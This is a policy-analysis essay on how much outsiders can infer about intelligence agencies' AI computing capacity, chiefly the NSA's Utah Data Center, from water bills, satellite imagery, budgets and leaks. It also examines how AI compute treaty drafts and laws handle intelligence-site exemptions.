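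In the *Wired* article *Why Does the NSA Want to Keep Its Water Usage a Secret?*, McMillan (2014) thought Sherman was making a big leap. Engineers can roughly estimate computing power from a building's electricity use, but water use is less reliable because some data centers cool their servers with misted air and others use evaporative towers. Jonathan Koomey, who studied energy use at Stanford University, told McMillan that nobody could give solid numbers without knowing more about the facility.

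Koomey's doubt applies less to a foreign intelligence service, which would know more about the facility than most readers of *Wired*. Photographs already showed its 36 cooling tower cells, so an analyst could tell that the NSA used evaporation to cool it.

The committee heard the appeal, case 14-03, on 19 March 2014. Vaughn Pickell, Bluffdale's attorney, argued on behalf of military lawyers that water use would reveal electricity use and therefore computing power. He added that releasing the records would violate federal law. The committee ruled 5–0 for the newspaper. Ernest Rowley, who represented local governments on the panel, said the water belonged to the public. Patricia Smith-Mansfield, the governor's designee, did not think the release would put the NSA at risk, Data Center Dynamics reports.

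Rowley's reason was about ownership and Smith-Mansfield's was an opinion, so the vote is poor evidence on whether Sherman's inference works. The vote does show how an agency can lose control of a fact it regards as secret. Bluffdale had created and held the records, as Carlisle pointed out in his appeal. A city's water bills therefore do not obviously meet the ownership condition in Executive Order 13526.

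Bluffdale released the records. Its council later voted unanimously to remove the state committee from the city's appeals process, so anyone whose request the city refused would have to appeal to the council and then go to court. According to the Associated Press' *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*, Pickell said the change was unrelated to the newspaper's request and followed a faster procedure in nearby West Valley City. Open-government advocates expected it to keep more records secret, since most people cannot afford a lawsuit. The committee no longer exists, and Utah State Archives' *State Records Committee Decisions & Orders* directs new appeals to a Government Records Office.

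### What the bills showed

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which managed the construction, had predicted that the center would need 1 million gallons of water a day, according to the Associated Press. The NSA expected about 1.7 million gallons a day at full load, and a later projection was 1.2 million.

Actual use was far below all of these. The table combines the bills released in 2014 with two later sets of figures from Bluffdale, published in the Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* and in Grist, an environmental news outlet.

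| Period | Gallons used | Average per day | Share of the 1 million forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | 6.2 million | 200,000 | 20% |
| December 2013 | 3.8 million | 123,000 | 12% |
| January 2014 | 4.9 million | 158,000 | 16% |
| February 2014 | 2.8 million | 100,000 | 10% |
| June 2021 to May 2022 | 128 million | 351,000 | 35% |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 126 million | 345,000 | 35% |

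The first set of bills peaked in July 2013. Bamford told the Associated Press that the center was probably "not up and fully running". He thought the NSA, which had built many data centers, was unlikely to have got the forecast wrong.

Mark Monroe, an executive at an engineering firm that designs data centers, agreed that the site was probably not at full capacity, but he thought the forecast and the bills measured different things. Designers calculate water use for the hottest hour of the hottest day with every machine running, he told Data Center Knowledge, and the average at a fully loaded site might be only 20 to 30 percent of that. In cool weather, a data center can also use outside air for cooling and evaporate no water. January's 4.9 million gallons do not fit the cool-weather explanation well. The NSA may have been adding or testing equipment.

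Monroe's rule still supports Bamford's conclusion about 2013. If the forecast of 1.7 million gallons was for the worst day, a full site would average 340,000 to 510,000 gallons a day over the year, and more in July, but the center used 200,000.

But outsiders hardly needed the bills to know this. July 2013 was before the center's scheduled opening in October, which electrical problems then delayed. The budget request had described a first phase with less than half the final power. KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* had also reported a local water official's statement that the center would take several years to reach its full demand. Still, the bills added some confirmation while the NSA was refusing to say whether the site was operating. They score low but not zero on the first of the four questions for a secrecy claim, which is whether the fact is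 new to a rival.

The later water bills cannot show whether the center was running at full capacity or at about a third of it. Water use averaged 351,000 gallons a day in 2021–22, about 21 percent of the 1.7 million forecast, which falls within Monroe's range for a fully loaded site. The same average is 35 percent of the 1 million forecast, so an analyst who assumed that water use is proportional to load would conclude that the center was running at about a third of its capacity.

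The water bills are no better at showing whether the center grew after that. Water use fell by less than 2 percent between the last two periods in the table, but the NSA could have added many machines in that time if it changed how it cooled them. It said in 2022 that it was working to replace evaporative cooling with dry coolers, which transfer heat to the air without using up water.

### From gallons to accelerators

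Suppose a foreign analyst has the latest figure, 126 million gallons in a year, and wants to estimate how many AI accelerators the NSA runs in Utah.

One method is to scale down from the forecast. If 65 megawatts of computing requires 1 million gallons of water a day, 345,000 gallons a day corresponds to about 22 megawatts. The result depends heavily on the forecast used, and a forecast of 1.7 million gallons gives only 13 megawatts.

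The analyst could instead calculate how much heat the water can remove. Evaporating one kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules. The year's supply weighed about 477 million kilograms, so evaporating all of it would have taken about 1.14 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules. Spread over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, that is an average of 36 megawatts.

The true figure for evaporation is lower, because some of the water leaves the site as liquid. An NSA spokesperson told the Standard-Examiner that the agency had returned more than 34.5 million gallons to Bluffdale and the Jordan River in 2021–22, about 27 percent of what it took. If the share was the same in 2024–25, evaporation removed about 26 megawatts of heat. Some of that heat came from the cooling machinery. Lux Ex Umbra assumes 0.6 kilowatts of electricity for every 3.5 kilowatts of cooling, which would leave between 22 and 23 megawatts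 for the computers.

The two methods then give similar estimates, partly by luck, since the analyst had no strong reason to prefer the lower forecast. The spokesperson's figure improved the estimate more than another year of bills would have. By 2022, the NSA's press office apparently saw little danger in helping people make the calculation that Sherman had warned about.

Converting megawatts to chips adds much more uncertainty. At the earlier rate of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 22 to 36 megawatts would run 22,000 to 36,000 H100-equivalents if the halls contained nothing else. If the halls contain only disks and codebreaking machines that cannot run AI models, the number is zero. The actual number could be anywhere in between, or higher if the halls contain newer accelerators, which do more work per watt.

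The upper end is also uncertain, because water use reflects only the heat removed by evaporation, and outside air or dry coolers may remove a good deal more. A cautious analyst would therefore keep the upper limit at 65,000 H100-equivalents, the number that the center's published design power could support. At best, the water bills reduce that limit by a little under half, and they do not raise the lower limit above zero.

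This barely changes what the analyst would conclude about codebreaking. By the earlier estimate, 22,000 accelerators would take 15 days to factor a 1024-bit RSA key and 65,000 would take five, but neither could feasibly factor a 2048-bit key.

The problem with the mix of equipment also affects Sherman's further claim that computing power shows how much intelligence the NSA collects. At Kahle's 2013 rate, 22 megawatts would run about 5 exabytes of disks. Modern drives hold much more for the same power, so an analyst would need to know how many old drives the NSA has replaced. The analyst would also need to know how full the drives are and how much of the data on them is useful.

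### The neighbours' water bills

Estimating a data center's heat output from its water use can give badly wrong results, as other sites in the area show. The closest comparison is the DataBank campus, also in Bluffdale, which rents space to companies. It has 2.5 times as much data center space as the NSA site but used only 7.7 million gallons of water in the year to September 2025, according to Grist. The NSA used about 16 times as much in total and about 41 times as much per square foot. Applying the evaporation method to DataBank's water bill would give an estimate of about 2 megawatts of heat removed for the whole campus.

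One DataBank building alone has a design capacity of 10 megawatts. Wes Swenson, who ran the company that built it, chose a system that circulates refrigerant instead of evaporating water, and later used a similar one at Novva, another data center company near Salt Lake City. The table applies the same conversion to sites for which the Standard-Examiner or Grist gives both water and power:

| Site and period | Gallons used | Power if all of it evaporated | Reported power |
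|---|---|---|---|
| DataBank building, June 2021 to May 2022 | 6.9 million | 2 megawatts | 10 megawatts (design) |
| Novva, October 2024 to September 2025 | 3 million | 0.9 megawatts | 30 megawatts (design in 2022) |
| Meta, 2024 | 35 million | 10 megawatts | 114 megawatts (average use) |

The design figures are upper limits, and the DataBank and Novva buildings may have been partly empty. The Meta campus in Eagle Mountain is a better test because the company reported the electricity it actually used, which was more than 1 million megawatt-hours in the year. The water method would have missed more than nine-tenths of that electricity.

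Meta's figures also show that trends in water use can understate growth in electricity use. Between 2021 and 2024, the campus a little more than doubled its water use while its electricity use rose nearly fivefold. An analyst who tracked only the water would have missed more than half of the growth in electricity use. The same could happen at the NSA site as it installs dry coolers.

In fairness to Sherman, these errors are all in one direction. Heavy water use is decent evidence that a site runs a lot of equipment, since the heat has to come from somewhere, while light use is consistent with almost any amount. The NSA's 126 million gallons therefore show that the center is busy, but not whether it is full. DataBank's bills could not have shown that its campus was busy.

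The comparison also suggests that if water use really had threatened a secret, the NSA could have chosen a cooling system like Swenson's, which would have cost more up front and used more electricity. That solution would not work for a compute declaration, because the register in the draft by Scher and colleagues records the chips themselves. The Utah records are good evidence that an agency can safely disclose indirect measures of size, but much weaker evidence that it can safely disclose an exact count of accelerators.

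### Utah's 2026 reporting law

Some companies also want to keep such figures private. In 2018 Eagle Mountain agreed to keep Meta's monthly water use confidential. Grist reports that neither the city nor Meta welcomed state representative Jill Koford's proposal to make data centers report their water use. The original version of the proposal would have published only combined totals, without naming any site.

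The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments* (2026), or H.B. 76, goes further in its final form. It covers data centers of at least 10,000 square feet that withdraw at least 75 acre-feet (about 24 million gallons) of water a year. Operators must estimate their water use before construction and report the actual amount every year. The state then publishes each site's withdrawals separately. Operators can keep some other details confidential, such as how they treat waste water.

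The NSA center uses about five times the threshold, but the law does not apply to it because the reporting duty covers only a "new large data center", meaning one that begins operations on or after 1 July 2026. The Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting* describes the exemption as also covering sites that were under construction before that date.

H.B. 76 contains no exemption for intelligence or military sites, so a new NSA center in Utah could meet the definition. The agency would probably refuse to report, citing section 6 of the National Security Agency Act, and the state could do little about it. The maximum fine is $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, which is about the same as the existing Utah Data Center's average monthly water bill of $36,417 reported in City Weekly's *Water Water* (2016).

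The exemption conceals very little about the existing center, because Bluffdale still releases the center's water use to journalists who ask. A compute treaty with the same cut-off would conceal far more, because it would leave out every cluster that intelligence agencies already operate, and towns don't keep records of the chips in them.

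## What satellites, permits and contracts already show

The Utah water bills could not show whether the NSA was adding machines there, but the American defence budget contains a hint. The Department of War's construction plan for 2027 to 2031 includes $471 million for an NSA "Mission Facility" at Camp Williams, the base where the Utah Data Center stands. The plan does not describe what the building will contain, but a foreign analyst can learn from it that the site is due to grow, roughly when, and at what cost.

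Rivals can already find the largest American computing sites and estimate how much power each one uses, so declaring those facts would tell them little. Public sources rarely show which chips a site contains, and rivals may miss small or rented sites, so a declaration covering these would reveal more.

### What overhead images show

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, keeps a public catalogue of AI data centers. Its researchers find possible sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite pictures, then examine high-resolution images of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

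The researchers also estimate power from the cooling equipment, which has to remove the computers' heat. They count the cooling units and their fans, estimate each unit's capacity from manufacturers' specifications, and subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity.

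Epoch expects such power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Larger errors occur when the researchers misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Images do not show which chips a data center contains, so Epoch usually infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by mid-2025 contains Nvidia's B200. This method does not work for the NSA, which publishes no record of its chip purchases and may fill a hall with disks or codebreaking machines.

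Even when a building certainly contains AI accelerators, the amount of AI compute it gets from each megawatt depends on the chip type. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists an Amazon site in Indiana with 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts of power for computing, and an Oracle site in Texas with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts. The Texas site gets nearly 1.6 times as much AI compute from each megawatt.

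Satellite images do not show how the chips are connected or what they are computing. Epoch's researchers say they sometimes do not know who uses a site, or what share of it each customer has. Repeated images reveal new buildings and cooling units, so an agency would struggle to keep a large expansion secret. But they might not reveal that an agency had replaced old chips with better ones in an existing hall, which a quarterly register would show.

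### How much outsiders have found

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in July 2026 that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They relied on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who tested software that recognises data centers in images. In his small sample, the software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence services may be able to do better.

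Smaller data centers are harder to detect because they look more like ordinary commercial buildings and there are many more of them to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and colleagues is about 600 times lower than the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

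Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch had located the facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but that share is out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the catalogue began with 13 large American sites. It now covers 96, and Epoch estimated on 3 December 2026 that they hold 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The early figure probably depended as much on how many sites the researchers had studied as on how many they could have found.

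Tracing chips to owners is easier than tracing them to buildings. Epoch linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. If the NSA had bought 5,000 accelerators, they would make up about 0.15% of that last group, far too few to notice in sales totals.

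The catalogue is also a poor guide to intelligence sites. Epoch prioritizes the biggest AI data centers and, with some exceptions, includes only those that began operating in 2024 or later. An older NSA hall could therefore be missing even though its location is public.

A government without spy satellites can obtain much of the same information by buying images from commercial suppliers, as Epoch does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis also relies on satellite images for a data-center model it sells to companies.

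### The paper trail

The NSA lists its main American locations on its website: the headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland, four cryptologic centers in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Texas, and offices in Alaska and Utah. In 2017, after a freedom-of-information request, the agency also released a page from Intellipedia, the intelligence agencies' internal encyclopedia. Intellipedia's *NSA facilities* (2017) names individual office buildings as well as the Utah Data Center.

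Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of large construction projects and invite public comment, which has made more detail public. The NSA's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement Addressing Campus Development at Fort George G. Meade* (2010) proposed 1.8 million square feet of data center and offices on part of the base's golf courses, at an estimated cost of $2.07 billion. The planned generators could supply 50 megawatts.

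The agency also said that up to 6,500 people would work there, although section 6 of the National Security Agency Act lets it withhold staff numbers. Residents and local officials had raised concerns about traffic, which is hard to assess without a headcount. A second review, the NSA's *Final Environmental Impact Statement for the East Campus Integration Program* (2017), covered a further expansion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Proposed NSA Headquarters Expansion Under Review* summarises the plan as five buildings with 2.88 million square feet and room for up to 13,300 staff.

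The Department of Defense's *FY 2012 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* contains a line for NSA "High Performance Computing Capacity", one of the computing centers at Fort Meade, with a requested authorization of about $861 million. In May 2013 the NSA announced the start of construction (*Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center*, 2013).

Data Center Dynamics' *US spy agency building another massive data center* used contract documents to report that the building would have 600,000 square feet, including 70,000 for the computers. A dedicated substation would supply 60 megawatts. Kiewit, one of the two builders, advertises its work online in *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*, which mentions several data halls, a chiller plant, and shielding against electromagnetic pulses and leaking electronic emissions.

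These figures are not enough to establish the center's purpose, because the published documents do not show whether the 60 megawatts includes power for cooling. If it all goes to the computers, they get 857 watts per square foot over 70,000 square feet, about a third more than in the Utah site's full design. That could mean Fort Meade has more processors and fewer disks. But if the 60 megawatts includes cooling, and total power is 1.4 times computing power, as Epoch often assumes, the computers get about 612 watts per square foot, slightly less than in Utah.

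Newer budgets disclose just as much about buildings. The NSA's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) requests money for a 760,000-square-foot operations building at Fort Meade, due for completion in November 2028. The agency argued that the alternatives were limited partly by "insufficient power and cooling infrastructure". A rival might find that admission more useful than the floor area, since it points to a constraint on the agency's work. The agency also requested $500 million to buy a campus it was leasing in San Antonio, including a data center.

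Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is one site known mainly from journalism. Bamford reported in 2012 that the NSA used Building 5300 there to develop codebreaking supercomputers. The five-story, 214,000-square-foot building cost $41 million and had a staff of 318 at the time. Bamford also reported a proposed expansion that would eventually need about 200 megawatts.

A former official told Bamford that a codebreaking advance at Oak Ridge was "enormous". Nobody can check that claim from the size of the building or the number of staff. No plausible machine could try every 128-bit AES key, so a real advance would have to involve a flaw, a better method or a weaker cipher.

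Britain has disclosed less about GCHQ, but it has published an official description of the agency's computing. In 2003 the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examined GCHQ's move to new headquarters in Cheltenham. Its report, *Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) New Accommodation Programme*, describes GCHQ as having one of Europe's largest computer complexes. The estimated cost of moving the agency's technical equipment rose from £40 million to £450 million. GCHQ reduced this to £308 million by moving in stages and keeping part of an old site open until 2012.

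A foreign analyst could infer that GCHQ had a lot of equipment and could not easily switch it off, but could not tell what kind of equipment it was. The US Department of War's construction plan includes $35 million for a new fire station at Menwith Hill, an American-run listening station in Yorkshire, and lists the fire station as an NSA project.

For each of the seven matters that a declaration could cover, the table shows what outsiders can usually learn from these sources about a large American site that the government acknowledges.

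| Matter | From images | From permits, budgets and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | Rarely | Usually |
| Chip type and number | No | Rarely |
| Power | Roughly, from the cooling | Often, as design capacity |
| Network | No | No |
| Use | No | In general terms |
| Changes over time | New buildings and cooling | Planned buildings and spending |

For such a site, the register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would mainly add the number and type of chips, how they are connected, and changes inside existing halls.

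### The WindsorGreen papers

In December 2016 an American security researcher using a search engine for internet-connected devices found an unprotected backup drive at New York University. The drive contained hundreds of pages about WindsorGreen, a codebreaking computer that the university, IBM and the Department of Defense were developing. The university took the files down after the researcher reported them. The Intercept's *NYU Accidentally Exposed Military Code-Breaking Computer Project to Entire Internet* (2017) revealed the project the following May.

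The WindsorGreen papers, dated 2005 to 2012, don't mention any intelligence agency, but one expert who read them assumed the machine was for the NSA. They include processor diagrams, mathematical proofs and a 164-page description of what the machine could do. WindsorGreen used a custom chip, a redesign of the one in an earlier machine, WindsorBlue. IBM expected the new chip to do at least twice as much work in half the area, and aimed to halve power use.

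If IBM met both goals, an agency that replaced its old chips with new ones could do four times as much codebreaking with the same electricity. Outsiders who tracked only the building's size and power would see no change.

WindsorGreen's design also revealed its purpose. Çetin Kaya Koç, a cryptography researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told The Intercept that only codebreaking, or perhaps computational biology, could justify such an expensive design. Andrew "Bunnie" Huang, a hardware researcher, compared WindsorGreen's power and performance figures with those of the world's leading public supercomputers and guessed that it would easily beat them at codebreaking.

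Huang roughly estimated that some algorithms had become about 100 times weaker against brute force, equivalent to losing fewer than seven bits of key length. He therefore thought people with long keys and modern algorithms were still safe. Another expert named old 1024-bit RSA keys as a possible target. Huang also pointed to SHA-1, a widely used but weak algorithm that produces digital fingerprints of files. He and Koç speculated that an agency might use the machine to forge the signature on a software update, so that a target would install spyware.

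The researcher who found the files argued that if China had copied them, the United States would have lost much of its lead in supercomputing. That risk comes from circuit diagrams and technical manuals, which a rival could use to build a similar machine, but a declared chip count would not help anyone build one.

However, The Intercept also gives a reason to keep capacity secret, which is that specialised machines help an agency most when its targets do not know how much computing power it has. This reason applies mainly to targets that still use weak encryption, since Huang could recommend long keys without knowing how many machines the NSA had.

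Hardware details can expose an agency's partners too. Documents leaked by Snowden show that GCHQ considered buying a WindsorBlue system in 2012 because more of its targets were encrypting their messages. The newspaper Dagbladet reported that Norway's intelligence service bought a system based on WindsorBlue. If a treaty required states to declare custom chips by type, matching entries in several countries' declarations could show which countries shared American codebreaking technology.

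### Rented computers

Some of the computers an agency uses may belong to a company. On 30 July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out AI accelerators, announced a plan with the defence contractor Leidos to offer a classified AI cloud to American intelligence agencies and the Department of War (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave would run the cloud in data centers approved for classified intelligence, where agencies could train AI models and use them to analyse images and other material.

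CoreWeave and Leidos disclosed no sites or sizes, and said the amount of computing would depend on agencies' needs and federal funding. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that the main constraint is security clearance, not a shortage of chips.

The NSA already uses a mixture of commercial clouds, a top-secret cloud, rented hardware and machines on its own premises, according to Jennifer Kron, whom the trade site Baxtel describes as the agency's chief finance manager. She said the choice depends on the mission. A rival who counted only the chips at Fort Meade and in Utah could therefore miss a substantial part of the computing the agency uses.

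Overhead images do little to help find a tenant. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators on one campus, drawing about 100 megawatts, and rents 4,000 of them to the NSA in a separate room. An estimate with Epoch's usual error could put the campus anywhere between about 70 and 140 megawatts, which is too imprecise to reveal the NSA's 4 megawatts. The room would also look no different from the rest of the building.

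A detailed declaration by the company could expose the NSA even if it named no customers. The register in the draft by Scher and colleagues records how chips are connected, so it might show that 4,000 of the company's 100,000 accelerators are connected only to one another. Banks and weapons manufacturers may also want isolated machines, so the entry alone would prove little. But the draft also requires notice before chips move. If the 4,000 chips arrived a few months after the NSA signed a published contract with the company, a Chinese analyst would have good reason to link the chips to the contract.

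Inspections could confirm the suspicion, because the company would have to explain why visitors needed a security clearance to enter that room. Leaving the room off the register might attract even more attention if the treaty body knew how many chips the company had bought.

An agency's exposure depends heavily on how detailed the declaration is. If the company reported only a total for the campus, the NSA's share would be combined with those of the company's other customers. An agency that rents part of a large commercial site could then be less exposed than one that owns a guarded building, whose chips would be listed separately.

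### What rivals would still learn

The claim that rivals already know about these sites holds up well for the large American ones but less well for Chinese ones. Epoch's catalogue consists mostly of American data centers, and Epoch warns that access to permits varies especially widely between countries. China publishes no construction budget for its signals-intelligence service comparable to the NSA's. Washington would therefore probably learn more about Chinese sites from an exchange of declarations than Beijing would learn about American ones.

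Officially confirming a location adds almost nothing when the NSA already lists it on its own website. Confirmation could matter more for a rented room or a station abroad. The NSA acknowledges that its staff work around the world, wherever there are American forces to support, but a host government may not have admitted every site. Confirming such a site could damage a secret partnership, the harm that the Supreme Court accepted in *Zubaydah*, even if journalists had already reported the address.

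Precise numbers are a more general problem for the agencies. The 60 megawatts at Fort Meade could run anything from almost no H100-equivalents to about 60,000, or more with newer chips. A register would replace that range with an exact count. The count would matter mainly to governments that still use 1024-bit RSA keys or Diffie-Hellman primes, which they should have replaced already.

Even for those governments, a chip count at one site leaves out the agency's other sites and custom machines. A low count at Fort Meade would be misleading if the NSA had rented 50,000 accelerators elsewhere. The register would reveal more if it covered every site, so an agency has a stronger reason to object to a complete list than to any single entry.

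A declaration would add the most to public knowledge at small sites. Satellite detection becomes unreliable even for sites far larger than the draft's limit, and a few racks in an existing building may need no new construction or environmental review. One modern rack of 72 accelerators would still have to appear in the register. If the NSA used that rack to transcribe calls at a listening post abroad, the entry could reveal a post that no satellite image or published budget had identified.

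## How laws and treaty drafts treat intelligence sites, and what an exemption costs

The simplest way to keep a small listening post off a register is to exempt it from the duty to declare. Lawmakers have written such exemptions before. An exemption can depend on who owns a site, what the site is for, or what harm disclosure would do. The choice of criterion largely determines how easily a state could misuse the exemption.

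### Exceptions in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems according to their purpose. Article 2(3) excludes those used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation uses them, and doesn't require anyone to show that complying would do damage. A translation model that a contractor runs only for an intelligence service is therefore outside the Act. If the service later lends the model to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act applies, because its recitals treat law enforcement as a separate purpose.

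The AI Act regulates AI systems and models and has no register of computing clusters. The nearest European equivalent to a compute declaration is in Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive (Directive 2023/1791). It covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for about 500 H100-equivalents, or some 30 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Every year, owners and operators must publish each site's municipality, floor area and installed power, along with how much data it receives, sends, stores and processes. For a site that stores intercepts, the data figures would reveal more about capability than a count of chips.

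Article 12 exempts data centers that are used for defence and civil protection, or that provide services "exclusively with the final aim of" either. It is unclear whether "exclusively" also applies to the first group. If it doesn't, a commercial data center with one defence customer might claim the exemption for its whole building. The article doesn't mention intelligence, so a civilian intelligence service would have to describe its work as defence or rely on the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state.

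The United States came closest to a compute register with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to require companies and other organisations to report large clusters, including "the existence and location of these clusters" and their total computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to clusters capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s in a 16-bit number format and 50,000 in the faster 8-bit format. The upper limit given earlier for the NSA's Utah Data Center, 65,000 H100-equivalents, falls between the two.

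In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have collected the information every quarter from "covered U.S. persons", meaning individuals, companies and other organisations. Neither the order nor the proposed rule needed an exception for intelligence agencies, because the duty to report fell on private holders of chips and the reports went to the agencies' own government. The duty would apparently not have applied to the NSA's own data centres, but a cloud company that rented chips to the NSA would have had to report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final.

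| Rule | What it leaves out | What that turns on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Purpose |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive, Article 12 | Data centers serving defence and civil protection | Purpose |
| US Executive Order 14110 and the proposed rule | Apparently, the government's own clusters | Owner |

None of these rules depends on whether disclosure would cause harm. The American classification order requires that an official be able to describe the damage disclosure could cause, but it governs secrecy in general, not the reporting of data centers.

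A purpose test does little damage in a domestic law like the energy directive. If a ministry wrongly labels a data center as a defence site, Europe's energy statistics become slightly less accurate. In a treaty, a rival would rely on the label for its own security but could not check it. An owner test is easier to check but no safer, because a government can buy the chips itself.

### What the treaty drafts propose

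Scher and colleagues do not exempt intelligence sites from the register. Each state must place every cluster above the limit in a declared facility. But Article VII, which covers checks on how chips are used, lets the technical body vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when they visit. According to the commentary, this is a way to make the agreement more acceptable to intelligence agencies and militaries, but other states might see the different treatment as unfair.

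Under a much harsher rule in the same article, the operator must switch off hardware if the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about it. Inspectors must then keep confirming that the hardware stays off. An agency that negotiated very light checks could therefore lose the use of its chips if those checks proved inadequate.

The draft would implicitly give agencies one strong protection. Inspectors can visit a suspected undeclared site at short notice only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, such as Fort Meade or a Chinese military base, but the other would probably treat a veto as evidence of cheating.

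The duty to declare also depends on jurisdiction, which creates a problem for bases abroad. An American cluster at Menwith Hill in Yorkshire would presumably belong on Britain's register. Britain would then have to describe equipment it does not own and that the United States might not want it to describe.

Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers at sensitive military facilities, because inspections and chip tracking there would carry a greater risk of leaking secrets. They also suggest keeping AI chips apart from other computers, because a monitor can learn little about the chips from a building's electricity use if other machines in it also use a lot of power.

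The NSA's best-known computing sites, at Fort Meade and Camp Williams, are hard to reconcile with this advice because both are military bases. The agency could put new accelerators in a separate building, but it would then lose the ambiguity of a mixed site like the one in Utah. The register would give the chip count in either case.

Baker and colleagues would require declarations from organisations that own or use large amounts of AI compute. Their examples are major AI companies and cloud providers, but the wording is broad enough to include an intelligence agency. They consider a declaration of ownership less sensitive than a declaration of use, because a declaration of use would contain model weights and algorithms that a competitor could exploit directly. They acknowledge that a rival could use a list of locations to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union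 shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same risk.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iran's state media claimed that the one in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran carried out the attack without a treaty register, so it is weak evidence that declarations would create new targets. It does show that an agency cannot escape the risk of attack by renting space in a commercial building, and that its presence there may endanger the other customers.

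*Verification for International AI Governance*, published by Harack, Trager and colleagues in July 2025, assumes that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail. It too advises governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, but it also looks for ways a state could prove that a secret site follows the rules.

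One method uses cryptographic commitments, short codes that identify a piece of data without revealing it. The agency's data center would produce a code for the data and programs in each computation. The agency would later take the originals to a neutral data center that both states had built and secured together. Software there would confirm that the originals matched the codes and test whether the computation had broken any rule, and only the result would leave the building.

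Harack and colleagues also suggest research on data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify before a military moved them to undisclosed locations. A verifier might then learn that the chips complied with the treaty without learning where they were. This method would meet the agencies' objection better than anything in the other proposals, but it is not yet available. They conclude that states cannot verify rules on data center computations today but could after about five years of serious effort.

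### What exempt accelerators could do

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so how much an exemption would weaken the ban depends on how quickly exempt chips could pass that total. The table uses the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, and its second column of times is for a run 100 times larger.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
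|---|---|---|---|
| The draft's limit | 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| A modest agency hall | 5,000 | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| Upper limit for the Utah Data Center | 65,000 | 4.3 hours | 18 days |
| Oracle's site in Texas | 1,019,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

These times assume the work divides perfectly among the chips, so real runs would take somewhat longer. The Utah figure is also only an upper limit.

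Even so, an intelligence site can look harmless or alarming depending on what it is compared with. At its ceiling, the Utah site would have about 6 percent of the computing power of the Texas site, far too little to compete with the biggest AI companies, but about 4,000 times as much as the treaty allows outside declared facilities. With that much computing power, the NSA could perform as many operations as it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, in roughly 13 hours.

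For a treaty, the comparison with the limit matters more. Inspectors would be watching the Texas site and could stop a forbidden run there. If they could not enter the Utah site, it could become one of the most powerful places in the world to train AI without supervision, even if it was small by commercial standards. An agency could also divide its chips among several halls. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could work together on one large run.

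Baker and colleagues explain that a state trying to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect, so verification is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Better cameras in commercial data centers would add little if the same government could run the work in an exempt building.

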